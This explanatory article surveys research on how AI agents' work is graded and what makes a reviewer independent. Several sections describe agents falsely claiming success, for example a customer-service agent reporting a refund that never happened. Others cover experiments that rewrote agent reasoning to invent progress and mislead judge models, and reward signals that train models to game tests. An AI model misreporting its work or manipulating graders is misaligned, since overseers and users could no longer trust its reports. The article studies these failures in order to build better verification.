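# Reviewer independence in the grading of AI agent output

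## How AI work is graded, and what it means for a reviewer to be independent

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a terminal, a web browser or a database. Agents write software, build financial models, book travel and draft research papers. Someone then has to decide whether the result is good enough to use, but agents produce so much that it is hard for people to judge each result individually. In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts in one repository. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) predicts that AI agents will do most of the checking of output on that scale.

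A grader can go wrong because the work is hard to judge. It can also approve work it never examined, basing its verdict on something else, such as the agent's own report of success. Reviewer independence guards against such approvals. Much of the research on it dates from 2026 and has appeared only as preprints, several of them by a single author and without peer review.

### From task to verdict

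Someone sets a task and its acceptance criteria, which are the conditions the result must meet. The author agent does the work and produces an artefact, such as a code change, a spreadsheet, a dataset or a new database record. It also gives an account of what it did, in a closing message and usually in written reasoning along the way. A reviewer (a program, a model, an agent with tools or a person) issues a verdict, and somebody acts on it.

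Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug. The agent edits the code and reports that it has fixed the bug, that all 212 tests pass and that the program now runs 18% faster. The edited code is the artefact. The report is the account, and its three claims need different evidence. To confirm the fix, a reviewer has to reproduce the bug in the old version and check that the same steps don't produce it in the new one. To confirm the claim about the tests, the reviewer has to run them and check that the suite still contains the 212 tests it had before. To confirm the speedup, the reviewer has to time both versions on the same machine, repeating the runs enough times that chance variation cannot explain the 18%.

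Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses a flight booking to distinguish what an agent reports from the outcome. The agent's last message may state that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The trajectory is the recorded sequence of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool outputs, so it contains both the agent's own words and output that the tools produced. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026), an early proposal for a common evaluation interface, would also include side effects such as database writes in a complete trajectory.

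The harm from a mistaken verdict depends on how the verdict is used. In software, developers submit a change as a pull request, and an approval often decides whether the change enters the shared code. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes a repository at the web company Vercel that receives over 400 pull requests a week. An agent reviews and merges 58% of them with no human reviewer, and the average time to merge has fallen from 29 hours to 10.9. These are the company's own figures, and the shorter merge time alone does not show how many faulty changes were merged. GitHub announced in September 2026 that its Copilot reviewer can now approve pull requests, according to a changelog entry cited in *Who Approved This?* (2026).

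*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises findings by Duma and colleagues that many AI-written pull requests received no review, and that automated agents did a substantial part of the reviewing that did take place. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that, in projects that merge some changes unreviewed, 69% of agents' changes to tests went in without review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. For human authors, the rates ranged from 8% to 14% across types of change. Projects seem to review changes less when they consider them less risky. That is understandable, but a weakened test suite makes every later bug fix harder to check.

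Verdicts also rank models on benchmarks and serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, where training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high grade. Rewarding wrong work there makes the model more likely to produce more of it, so a grading error affects more than the single case. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, explain how this happens with software tests: far more programs pass a given test suite than meet the specification, and an agent that works only to pass the tests has no incentive to tell them apart.

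### What each kind of reviewer receives

Reviewers differ a good deal in what they get to see. For the bug fix, the differences look like this:

| Reviewer | What it receives | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Executable tests | The code, which the tests run | Whether the tested behaviour is right |
| Model reading the trajectory | Messages, tool calls and tool outputs | Whether the record contains a run with 212 passes |
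| Model reading extracted text | The text of the changed files | Whether the edit looks like a plausible fix |
| Agent with tools | A copy of the files and the means to run them | All three claims, if it runs the right checks |
| Person | Anything from the closing message to full access | Whatever the person takes the trouble to open |

According to Anthropic, a solution passes on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified only if it fixes the failing tests and breaks none of the existing ones. A confident write-up cannot affect this kind of review, because tests check the code, not the agent's account of it. But tests catch only the errors that someone thought to test for, and often the agent that wrote the code also wrote the tests. Sion and April point out that code and tests can both follow from one misreading of the specification, so the code passes even though both are wrong. Eigner and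 colleagues find the same gap in research, where a proof checker or statistics package reliably checks the formal statement or script it receives, but not whether that input matches the researcher's claim.

A language model that judges only by reading can use nothing beyond its input and what it already knows. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes the model's verdict as $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$, where $x$ is the thing to be judged and $C$ is the accompanying context, such as a rubric (a list of written criteria, each judged met or unmet). If the author agent wrote everything in $x$, the verdict depends on what that agent chose to write.

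*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared several grader designs on investment-banking tasks. The author agent delivers spreadsheets and slide decks, and the rubric for a typical task has about a hundred criteria. AutoRubric reads the trajectory, including tool outputs, but never opens the delivered files. Archipelago compares the file system before and after the work, extracts the content of the changed documents and passes it to a model. Extraction loses information. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which supplied the tasks, notes that it replaces spreadsheet formulas with their values, so a reader of the extracted text cannot tell a calculated number from one the agent typed in.

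Dücker and colleagues built their own system, Gandalf, which gives a grading agent a terminal and a temporary copy of the finished workspace and lets it choose which files to open and what code to run. The grading agent still sees the author agent's account of the work, because Gandalf's prompt includes the author agent's final message alongside the criteria.

Researchers usually measure the other reviewers against people, who disagree among themselves. Two investment bankers who judged the same criteria for Dücker and colleagues agreed on 92.1% of them. In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), pairs of experts who assessed AI-written software disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of their judgements. Human reviewers also depend on the evidence they are given. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) argues that a human "in the loop" is no real control if that person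 gets the wrong evidence or arrives after the change has taken effect. A developer who approves a change after reading only "all 212 tests pass" has not reviewed the change itself.

### False acceptance and false rejection

A reviewer's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong work that it approves, and its false rejection rate is the share of correct work that it rejects. Measuring either rate requires a reference outcome, which is the best available independent label of whether the work is correct, such as the result of a hidden test or an expert judgement.

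If 70 of 100 submissions are correct, a reviewer that approves everything is 70% accurate. It never rejects correct work, but its false acceptance rate is 100% because it approves all 30 wrong submissions. A second reviewer that rejects 24 of the 30 wrong submissions and 24 of the 70 correct ones is also 70% accurate (24 plus 46 correct verdicts). Its false acceptance rate is 20% and its false rejection rate is about 34%. Someone who uses only approved work is better off with the second reviewer, because about 12% of the submissions it approves are wrong (6 of 52), compared with 30% for the first.

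Accuracy can be misleading on real datasets too. Of the 2,464 banking criteria in Dücker and colleagues' dataset, 66.3% are met, so a reviewer that always answers "met" is 66.3% accurate without finding any faults. Dücker and colleagues therefore score reviewers by F1 on the unmet criteria. This measure combines the share of unmet criteria that a reviewer finds with the share of its objections that are justified, and is zero for a reviewer that never objects.

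Some reviewers do approve everything. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) tested two verifier agents on 30 dossiers of evidence about computer networks. Six were clean, and 24 each contained one planted fault of four possible types, such as an outdated snapshot or a monitoring summary in place of raw device output. Both agents accepted all 30, so their accuracy was 20%. The same behaviour would score 66.3% on the banking criteria, because the accuracy of a reviewer that always approves is just the share of submissions that deserve approval. A rule-based checker rejected all 24 faulty dossiers, though the researchers had written it to catch exactly those four types of fault.

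Ordinary programs can also approve work without checking it. *Silent Success* (2026) describes a software release gate that counted violations among the checks that had produced a result, and passed if there were none. The count was also zero when no checks ran, so the gate kept passing for two weeks.

Less extreme cases show why a reader needs both rates. In *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) had small language models approve or reject actions that agents proposed on simulated data systems. Qwen3-4B, reading data from the same upstream source as the agent, was right 60.1% of the time. It approved 75.0% of the unsafe actions and rejected 12.1% of the safe ones. Phi-4-mini, reading a separately maintained copy, was right 53.7% of the time, but it approved 25.4% of the unsafe actions and rejected 62.8% of the safe ones. Choosing by accuracy would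 favor Qwen3-4B, even though it approved about three times as many unsafe actions.

A reviewer's design can greatly change these rates. For agents that operate a browser or desktop, *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports false acceptance rates of at least 45% and at least 22% for two earlier graders, and near zero for its own redesigned grader. Giving the older graders the same underlying model as the new one improved them only modestly. Errors in the reference labels carry over into all such figures, and experts disagree often enough that a difference of a few percentage points between two reviewers may mean little.

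### Independence as a property of the path to the verdict

A reviewer's independence depends on where it gets its facts as well as on who it is. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a single-author preprint, defines independence by four conditions: the reviewer has not seen the conversation that produced the work, has no memory of earlier review rounds, is not subordinate to the author agent and runs on a different model. Standards for critical software also call for managerial and financial separation, which matters most when a company grades its own systems. These conditions are sensible, but a model from another developer, in a fresh session, may still have no evidence except the message that all 212 tests pass.

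*Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes the use of coding agents on a commercial design product, instead calls verification source-independent when the evidence comes from a system distinct from the action that started the process. This does not require another person, organisation or model. After a deployment, for instance, the server's reply that it accepted the request does not prove that the new version is running, so someone has to query the running service.

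It therefore makes more sense to define independence by how the reviewer gets from the artefact to the verdict. A reviewer is independent of the author agent to the extent that a fault in the artefact can change the verdict, regardless of what the author agent wrote, read, altered or overlooked. Independence in this sense comes in degrees and can vary between claims. For example, a reviewer might rerun the 212 tests but accept the 18% figure without checking it. Independence is also distinct from skill, since Phi-4-mini had an independent copy of the data and still rejected most of the safe actions.

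A reviewer can fail to be independent of the author agent in four ways. It may take its facts from the author agent's account, treating the statement "212 tests pass" as proof that they do. It may consult the same faulty evidence source, such as an out-of-date copy of the data, and find that everything matches. It may run its checks in an environment that the author agent has changed, for example by deleting a test that would have failed. Or it may use the same model or a similar one, and miss an error for the same reason that the author agent made it.

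Public documentation rarely shows how a system protects this path. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers, technical documents and governance texts about agents. Monitoring traces were clearly visible in 37 of them, but the validator's independence was clearly visible in only 4. The sample favoured technically detailed sources, which makes the low figure more striking, but the audit cannot show controls that companies keep private.

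Adding a second reviewer helps only if that reviewer doesn't always make the same mistakes as the first. If each of two reviewers approves one in five wrong submissions, requiring both approvals lets through one in 25 when their errors are unrelated, but still one in five when they err on the same submissions. Zheng and colleagues give an example of a shared error, in which a change to a database's structure needs prior approval. Someone revokes the approval, but two interfaces both draw on a copy of the data from before the revocation. Two different models can then both wrongly conclude that the approval stands, and only a fresh read from a separate source reveals the revocation. Two AI systems that misread a claim in the same way will also agree, so Eigner and colleagues refuse to count agreement between systems as evidence that a check addressed the original claim.

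Researchers need to measure which differences between reviewers lead them to make different mistakes. In an experiment with 46 planted faults, Sion and April found that a verifier without access to the builder's conversation detected more faults than the builder's own tests did, but using a verifier from another provider did not improve detection further. In the bug-fix example, a second model that reads the same closing message has little basis for disagreeing with the first. Running the original 212 tests on a clean copy of the repository could show that both models' verdicts are wrong.

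## How a reviewer comes to approve a report it has not checked

Suppose the reviewer in the bug-fix example is a language model. It receives the bug report, the edited code and the agent's closing message, but it cannot run anything. The two criteria in its rubric are that the bug is gone and that the existing tests still pass.

In its closing message, the agent claims that all 212 tests pass. The reviewing model compares this claim with the rest of its input. The edit is in the function that the bug report mentions, the new code looks reasonable, and 212 is a plausible number of tests for a project of this size. Nothing in the input contradicts the claim, but a failing test would only show up if someone ran the suite. The model then writes "All 212 tests pass" as its own finding, marks the criterion as met, judges the edit plausible and issues a pass.

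A reviewer can approve an inaccurate report even when nobody has lied. For example, the agent may have run the test suite, seen 212 passes and then made one more edit that broke something.

A reviewer can write "All 212 tests pass" after running the suite on a clean copy or after only reading a claim that they pass. Asking for a rationale doesn't help much, since a language model can write a fluent one from whatever text it has. The reviewer's own trajectory shows whether it ran the tests, because it either contains a test command with its output or doesn't. Anyone who receives only the verdict, the score and the rationale cannot tell whether the reviewer ran them.

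*Gaming the Judge* (2026), a study of models that judge web-browsing agents, documents a case in which a reviewer approved a failed run despite having evidence of the error. The task was to find a hot-spring package in Beppu, Japan, starting on March 30, but the agent clicked on March 31. Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed the agent's actions, reasoning and screenshots and failed the run, citing the wrong date. The researchers then replaced the agent's reasoning with text claiming that it had selected March 30 and that the system had confirmed the date, but left the click and the screenshots unchanged. This time the model passed the run and wrote that the agent had correctly applied the required filters.

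### Changing only the agent's reasoning

The researchers first set up two live browsing agents on the same model, GPT-5 mini, and gave them 50 randomly chosen web tasks. They told one agent to describe any problems plainly, and the other to write confidently and present problems as minor. The two agents completed nearly the same share of tasks. But the confident agent's judged success rate was 19.6 percentage points above its true rate when GLM-4.1V was the judge, and 22.9 points above it when GPT-4o was.

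These gaps include any overrating that the judges would have given to plain reasoning as well. Telling an agent how to reason can also change what it does. To separate the text from the behaviour, the main experiment in *Gaming the Judge* worked with finished runs. It represents a run of $K$ steps as

$$T = \big((o_i, c_i, a_i)\big)_{i=1}^{K}$$

where $o_i$ is what the agent observed at step $i$ (such as a screenshot), $c_i$ is its written reasoning and $a_i$ is its action. A model, Claude Sonnet 4, rewrote every $c_i$ and left every $o_i$ and $a_i$ alone. The correct verdict therefore stays the same, and a judge that works from the observable evidence should not change its own.

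The experiment covered 800 runs on 659 tasks, with nine models as judges. Some rewrites changed only the tone, making the agent sound more confident or more deliberate. In others, the agent claimed progress it had not made, blamed the website for problems that did not exist, or quietly redefined the task to fit what it had done.

Invented progress misled reviewers the most. GPT-4o approved 29.2% of the failed runs when it saw the original reasoning and 56.5% when the reasoning included invented progress. It also reversed 41.8% of its earlier failure verdicts. This second result is useful because it does not depend on the reference labels. GPT-5 supplied those labels for 500 of the 800 runs, and the researchers checked it against a single human annotator on only 50 tasks.

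A confident tone with no new claims had a smaller effect, typically 5 to 10 points. The judges also differed widely, in ways their ordinary accuracy did not predict. On the original runs, o4-mini and GLM-4.1V had almost the same F1 score (0.87 and 0.86). When invented progress was added, o4-mini approved about 14% of the failed runs and GLM-4.1V approved more than 50%.

When the researchers gave GPT-4o written captions in place of the screenshots, invented progress still raised its false acceptance rate by 17.5 points, so weak image reading is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Some judges also accepted a different result from the one requested. In one run, the agent failed to identify a hotel and submitted a contact form instead, and the judge, persuaded by the rewritten reasoning, counted this as success.

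A model wrote all of this text under instructions to mislead. The experiment shows that such text misleads these judges, but it can't show how often agents write it unprompted.

### Adding an ordinary closing message

The result was different with ordinary messages and code. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) took 2,100 patches (proposed code changes) that 21 agent configurations had written for 100 software issues from SWE-bench Verified. The judges saw the issue and the patch but could not run code. Each judge assessed every patch under three conditions, in random order: with no message, with the agent's own final message, and with a message the same agent had written about another issue. The benchmark's tests had already established which patches worked.

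The agent's own message did not detectably make the judges approve more failed patches, although Li had predicted that it would. Adding it to the patch changed the false acceptance rate by −1.47 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, −0.49 for GPT-5 mini and +0.61 for GPT-6 Sol. Each estimate comes from about 820 failed patches, and the upper ends of the 95% intervals lie between 1 and 3.5 points. The unrelated message made no detectable difference either.

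The paper is a single-author preprint without peer review. Its analysis plan is in a private repository, so outsiders cannot confirm that it came first. An outage also removed most of the data for a fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5. Random assignment and a placebo message still make this a stronger test of ordinary messages than a comparison of agents that happen to write differently.

| | *Gaming the Judge* | Li |
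|---|---|---|
| Work under review | Web-browsing runs | Code patches |
| Direct evidence shown | Actions and screenshots | The patch |
| Text that changed | Reasoning at every step | One closing message |
| Nature of the text | Rewritten, often to mislead | As the agent wrote it |
| Compared with | The original reasoning | No message |
| Judges | Nine models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Sol |
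| Change in false acceptance | Up to about 30 points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V | −1.47 to +0.61 points |

Both experiments gave the judge direct evidence, so its presence alone cannot explain the difference. The difference may depend more on how much the judge needs the agent's text to understand the evidence. A browsing record consists largely of clicks on numbered page elements, which are hard to follow without commentary. When *Gaming the Judge* removed the agent's reasoning, the share of real successes that o4-mini recognised fell by about 13 points. A patch is easier to read by itself, and in Li's test the closing message changed the approval of working patches by less than half a point. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly.

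The texts also differ in what they add. An agent that submits a patch already implies that it considers the bug fixed, so an ordinary closing message may tell the judge little new. Invented progress adds specific false facts at step after step. Reversing the meaning of a closing message is an intermediate case, and it can affect the verdict. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), a workshop paper on customer-service agents, reports a preliminary test that turned admissions of failure in closing messages into confident claims of completion. Judges changed their verdicts in roughly 20% to 25% of cases.

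Newer judges may be harder to mislead. GPT-5 mini is the only model that was tested in both main experiments, and it was among the more resistant models on the web tasks too. GPT-4o's 27-point increase is a poor predictor of how GPT-5 mini would judge a patch.

Together, the results show that seeing the agent's account does not always inflate approval. Li's test used ordinary messages, so the results don't show how a deliberately false message would affect a reviewer of code. They also don't cover a reviewer that receives only the closing message, whose verdict depends entirely on what the agent wrote.

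Withholding the message does not make the reviewer check anything, either. When Li's judges saw only the issue and the patch, they still approved a large share of the failed patches because the code looked plausible. Across 35 agent configurations, the median share approved was 40% for GPT-6 Sol and about 66% for each of the other two judges.

### False success in ordinary runs

How much this matters depends on how often agents claim success after failing, which Advani calls false success. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that it has updated a reservation and processed a $686 refund, but the database contains no record of either.

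The data come mainly from tau2-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service and compares the final database state with the correct one. Of 9,876 runs by eight model families, 1,730 failed. In 616 of these failures (36%) the agent claimed to have finished, in 753 it acknowledged that it had not, and the remaining 361 were ambiguous. Text patterns were used to sort the closing messages into these groups, and the results matched human labels in 91.5% of a 200-run sample.

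The rate of false success ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen is a reasoning model, but in the runs that Advani inspected, it tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. False success made up nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks, but 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can check the state of the system independently. Telecom was the only domain with such a check, so other differences between the tasks might explain the lower rate.

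In a second benchmark, AppWorld, agents write "success" or "fail" to a database field, so no one has to interpret their messages. Agents recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had such an entry. This figure excludes runs that stopped without an entry and agent designs that always write "success" when they finish, so it does not describe agents in general.

Advani then asked five models to judge a sample of the customer-service runs. The measure was AUROC, here the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspect than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5. With the full trajectory, the best judge scored 0.576. Trying five different prompts raised the maximum only to 0.640, scored by Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it did not see the closing message. Removing that message helped some judges slightly and made DeepSeek-R1 a little worse. No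 judge scored above 0.605 when everything the agent had written was removed, leaving only the customer's requests and the tool outputs.

This fits Li's null result better than it first appears, because in both studies the judges made many errors and hiding the agent's final message corrected few of them. Advani still attributes the errors mainly to confident language, because judges rated runs with completion language as 0.27 to 0.36 more complete, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs with failure language. That gap is weak evidence of gullibility, since an agent that admits failure gives the judge correct information that should lower the score. The test with rewritten messages is better evidence, though Advani describes it as only preliminary.

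The AppWorld test measured how well judges separated failed runs that claimed success from failed runs that admitted failure. Advani reports a best AUROC of 0.54 and treats it as another failure of the judges, but a judge that correctly rejected every run with equal confidence would have scored 0.5.

A simple statistical classifier, trained on the wording of past runs, separated false from real successes much better than the judges did, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on new customer-service tasks. If people review the 10% of runs that the classifier ranks as most suspect, they find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% when the best judge ranks the runs. Half of the runs in the classifier's selection are false alarms. Like the judges, the classifier does not look up the refund. It has learned which phrases tend to appear when a refund is missing. Its AUROC fell below 0.70 when Advani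 trained it on airline tasks and applied it to retail tasks, or the reverse. It is therefore useful for deciding which runs to check first but not for approving work.

### What better instructions can achieve

One remedy is to tell the reviewer not to believe the agent. *Gaming the Judge* tested a prompt that told judges to base their verdicts on the actions and screenshots and warned that the agent's thoughts might be wrong. The prompt reduced the effect of invented progress from 27 to 18 points for GPT-4o and from 7.5 to 3 points for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, but made little difference for Pixtral-12B (36 to 32 points). Having the judge list the task's key requirements before deciding also helped, but less consistently.

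More computation brought limited gains. Invented progress inflated GPT-4o's false acceptance rate by nearly 93% with a majority vote over 4 verdicts, and by about 84% with a vote over 32. A vote cannot correct an error that most of the verdicts share. Claude Sonnet 4 improved more when it could reason for longer, but invented progress still had a substantial effect.

Strong warnings, or removing the agent's reasoning, also lowered the share of real successes that judges recognised by 10 to 20 points. The researchers conclude that these defences mostly make judges stricter and do little to help them tell real from invented progress. For the bug fix, a stricter reviewer would reject more false reports but also more good patches, without running a test in either case.

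A more specific approach is to tell the reviewer what evidence to look for. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) studies over-crediting, the paper's term for approving a run that reads well but failed. A model first uses a general rubric to judge a set of runs with known outcomes. It then sees the runs it misjudged, with the correct labels, and rewrites the rubric to refer to observable signs of success or failure. The researchers repeat these steps, keep the rubric that agrees best with a separate set of labelled runs, and apply it unchanged to new runs.

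On 52 failed customer-service runs, the judge approved nine with the general rubric and six with the revised one. With the general rubric, it over-credited the three runs that made the difference, scoring each 0.85 or higher out of 1. In one, the agent described how much a customer would save by downgrading some flights but never made the change. In another, it assured the customer that a certificate was immediately available without verifying the order. In the third, the booking tool returned an error because the payment amounts did not add up, but the agent reported a successful booking.

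The evidence for the method itself is thin. Quinn and colleagues describe the reduction as roughly half, but a drop from nine to six is one third, and chance could easily produce a difference of three runs. On a second benchmark, which simulates online shopping, the judge approved almost the same number of failures with either rubric (23 and 22 of 47). The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that also served as the agent. With either rubric, it recognised only two of the ten successful customer-service runs. When the researchers kept the general rubric and added four labelled examples instead, the judge approved 17 of the 52 failures.

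A judge can correctly reject a run but give a poor reason. In the run with the payment error, the booking failed because of the payment, but the judge using the revised rubric cited the criterion on successful authentication. A breakdown by criterion flagged more relevant criteria. Someone who read only the short rationale would have learned that the run had failed but looked for the fault in the wrong place.

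A careful reader can still get the payment case right, because the tool's error message is in the trajectory. A rubric for the bug fix could similarly require the reviewer to find the test command and its output, confirm that the run came after the last edit, and mark the criterion as unmet if either is missing. This would expose a claim that no test run supports. The reviewer would still depend on the trajectory being complete, and to find a fault that the agent's own commands did not reveal, it would have to open the files and run something itself.

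## What a reviewer gains by opening and running the work

Suppose an agent builds a spreadsheet that lists revenue for twelve months and shows a total of 4,830. The total is correct, but the agent typed it in as a number instead of using a formula that adds up the months. Nobody notices until a colleague revises the figure for March and the total stays at 4,830. The rubric requires the total to be calculated from the monthly figures.

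A reviewer that receives only extracted text cannot judge this criterion, because a calculated total and a typed one both appear as "4,830". The trajectory may help more. Agents often create spreadsheets by writing a short program, and a careful reader can find a line that puts 4830 into the cell. But the program may instead add up the months and write only the result to the file, in which case the line looks like a calculation even though the cell contains a fixed number. A later step may also have changed the cell, so the reader has to work out the file's final state from the earlier steps.

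A reviewer with the file can look at the cell. It can also add 100 to the March figure, recalculate, and see whether the total changes. That test works however the agent built the spreadsheet.

Dücker and colleagues sorted the criteria in their banking dataset into nine groups by the kind of check each requires. In their judgement, six of these kinds of check depend on properties that are lost when files are converted to text or images, such as formulas, layout settings and references between files. A grader that opens the files should therefore make fewer mistakes, and their comparison of four graders measures the reduction.

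### Four graders on investment-banking work

The researchers drew 24 tasks at random from the 100 in BankerToolBench. A typical task, such as valuing a company or modelling a merger, takes a banker five hours. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 12 of the tasks and GLM-5 the other 12, once each. Two practising investment bankers independently judged every criterion using the original files, and a senior reviewer resolved their disagreements. The resulting dataset, BankerVerifierBench, is public and contains 2,464 labelled criteria.

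Of the four graders, AutoRubric reads the trajectory, Archipelago reads extracted text, and Gandalf works in a copy of the finished workspace. The fourth, Agent-as-a-Judge, which Zhuge and colleagues introduced, can also open files, but it follows a workflow its designers set, whereas Gandalf's model decides for each criterion what to open and run.

The main measure is F1 on the unmet criteria, because plain accuracy flatters a grader that rarely objects. Let $TP$ be the number of unmet criteria that the grader marks as unmet, $FP$ the number of met criteria that it wrongly marks as unmet, and $FN$ the number of unmet criteria that it wrongly accepts. Then

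$$P = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Precision is the share of the grader's objections that are justified, and recall is the share of unmet criteria that it finds. On an average pass through the dataset, Gandalf found 716 of the 831 unmet criteria and raised 111 unjustified objections. Its precision was 0.866, its recall was 0.862, and its F1, the harmonic mean of the two, was 0.864. A useful grader has to score clearly above 0.504, the F1 of a grader that always answers "unmet".

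The researchers also tested the graders on a second dataset, in which agents act as personal assistants that manage schedules, send messages and make bookings. It has 24 tasks and 396 criteria, 59.6% of which are unmet. The table shows the share of criteria that each grader got wrong and its model cost for one pass, when all four ran on Gemini 3 Flash.

| Grader | What it works from | Banking: errors | Banking: cost | Assistant tasks: errors | Assistant tasks: cost |
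|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | Files and tools, steps chosen by the model | 9.2% | $9.81 | 5.3% | $7.68 |
| Archipelago | Extracted text and a list of file changes | 10.3% | $46.73 | 21.8% | $1.53 |
| AutoRubric | Trajectory | 11.1% | $80.92 | 7.6% | $1.43 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Files, steps set by a workflow | 18.5% | $53.25 | 19.8% | $12.12 |

On the banking tasks, the gain from opening the files was small. Gandalf's F1 of 0.864 was close to Archipelago's 0.852, and chance could explain the difference. The gap was much wider with GPT-5.4 as the underlying model (0.892 to 0.765), mainly because Archipelago then wrongly rejected many more criteria.

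Gandalf's clearer advantage on the banking tasks was its lower cost. AutoRubric sends the whole trajectory to the model again for each of about a hundred criteria per task, while Gandalf opens the files and then judges half the rubric in one session. Gandalf was the only grader that cost less than the $14.36 spent producing the 24 pieces of work. On the assistant tasks, which have far fewer criteria each, AutoRubric cost less than a fifth as much as Gandalf and was nearly as accurate, with an F1 of 0.934 against Gandalf's 0.955. A trajectory is good evidence of whether the agent sent a message, because it contains both the tool call and the tool's reply.

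### Where the errors fell

The banking results, broken down by kind of check, only partly support the case for opening files. The table gives error rates for seven of the nine kinds.

| Kind of check | Gandalf | Archipelago | AutoRubric | Agent-as-a-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculate a figure from its inputs | 7.0% | 9.0% | 11.8% | 19.3% |
| Compare a stated value with its source | 4.8% | 5.3% | 5.9% | 11.8% |
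| Apply accounting conventions | 10.9% | 13.0% | 16.2% | 23.9% |
| Check dates and the order of periods | 7.0% | 14.1% | 11.1% | 12.2% |
| Judge fonts, colours and layout | 16.1% | 16.2% | 17.0% | 25.0% |
| Trace a value between sheets or files | 15.4% | 14.5% | 14.1% | 28.8% |
| Check disclosures and written claims | 10.3% | 8.0% | 9.3% | 14.5% |

Gandalf did better where it could recalculate something. On checks of whether a stated value matched its source, the three best graders scored within about a point of each other, because the value appears in both the trajectory and the extracted text. Surprisingly, access to the files gave no advantage in tracing values from one sheet or file to another, even though extraction destroys such links. Every grader had difficulty with this. None of the nine kinds corresponds exactly to the typed-in total, so the study doesn't show how often each grader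 would have caught it.

Total error also doesn't show whether a grader is too strict or too lenient. Archipelago's 21.8% error on the assistant tasks consisted almost entirely of false rejections. The published counts imply that it approved only about 3% of the unmet criteria, less than Gandalf (6%) or AutoRubric (10%), but rejected half of the met ones. One likely reason is that a sent message or a new booking may leave little trace in the files, so a grader that looks for it there concludes that it never happened. On the banking tasks, Archipelago's false acceptance rate works out to about 12%, slightly below Gandalf's 14%, though the difference is within chance. Missing evidence can make a reviewer either too strict or too lenient, depending on what it assumes when it finds nothing.

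The choice of model affected false acceptance more than the choice between Gandalf and Archipelago did. With GPT-6.1 Sol in place of Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf had almost the same F1 (0.849), but it approved about 3% of the unmet banking criteria instead of 14%, and rejected about 16% of the met ones instead of 7%. Both versions had the same files and tools. Someone who chose between them by F1 alone would miss the roughly fivefold difference in how often they approved unmet criteria.

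The comparison cannot isolate the effect of access, because the graders also differ in their prompts, their workflows and the number of criteria they judge at once. Dücker and colleagues built Gandalf and gave it written guidance on banking conventions that the other three graders did not receive, although switching this guidance off made no measurable difference to F1. The assistant dataset is internal to their company, so outsiders cannot repeat that half of the study. Each task has only one attempt.

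A fifth grading system, RewardKit, provides a partial check. Another team developed it at about the same time, and it also lets an agent choose what to open and run in the workspace. With three of the four models tested, its F1 on the banking tasks was statistically indistinguishable from Gandalf's, and it cost 24% to 44% less. On GPT-5.4-Mini, RewardKit scored 0.885 with its standard inputs and 0.884 when it was also given the agent's trajectory, the task instruction and further data tools. At least on these tasks, a grader that could open the work did not measurably improve when it also had the record of how the agent produced it.

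### Research papers with and without the code

A scientific paper is itself the work under review, but much of it describes other work, such as the experiments behind its results table. A reviewer who receives only the manuscript has to take the numbers in that table on trust.

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Luo and colleagues that tested how well audits detect hidden methodological failures in AI-produced research, with and without the records of the underlying work. The set of cases was balanced, so guessing would be right about half the time. Audits based on the manuscript alone were right 53.7% of the time, and audits with the records were right 81.5% of the time. Some of the failures arose naturally and the researchers induced others, so the size of the gain may not carry over to ordinary papers.

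For *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents write 117 computer science papers and kept the code and logs. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system that reads only the manuscript, gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, compared with 5.59 for human papers accepted by the ICLR 2025 conference and 5.34 for rejected ones. Agents that could also inspect the code and logs gave lower scores, by 0.85 points for Claude Code, 0.86 for Kimi Code and 0.42 for Codex.

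The lower scores are weak evidence for the value of access, because the second review used different models and instructions. The Stanford reviewer also barely separated accepted from rejected human papers. Its scores for the two groups differed by 0.25 points, compared with 1.52 for human reviewers. The researchers' own inspection is more informative. They compared the numbers in each paper with the output files and found mismatches in 5% of the papers by Codex, 31% by Claude Code and 77% by Kimi Code. Someone reading the manuscript alone cannot find such a mismatch unless the paper also contradicts itself.

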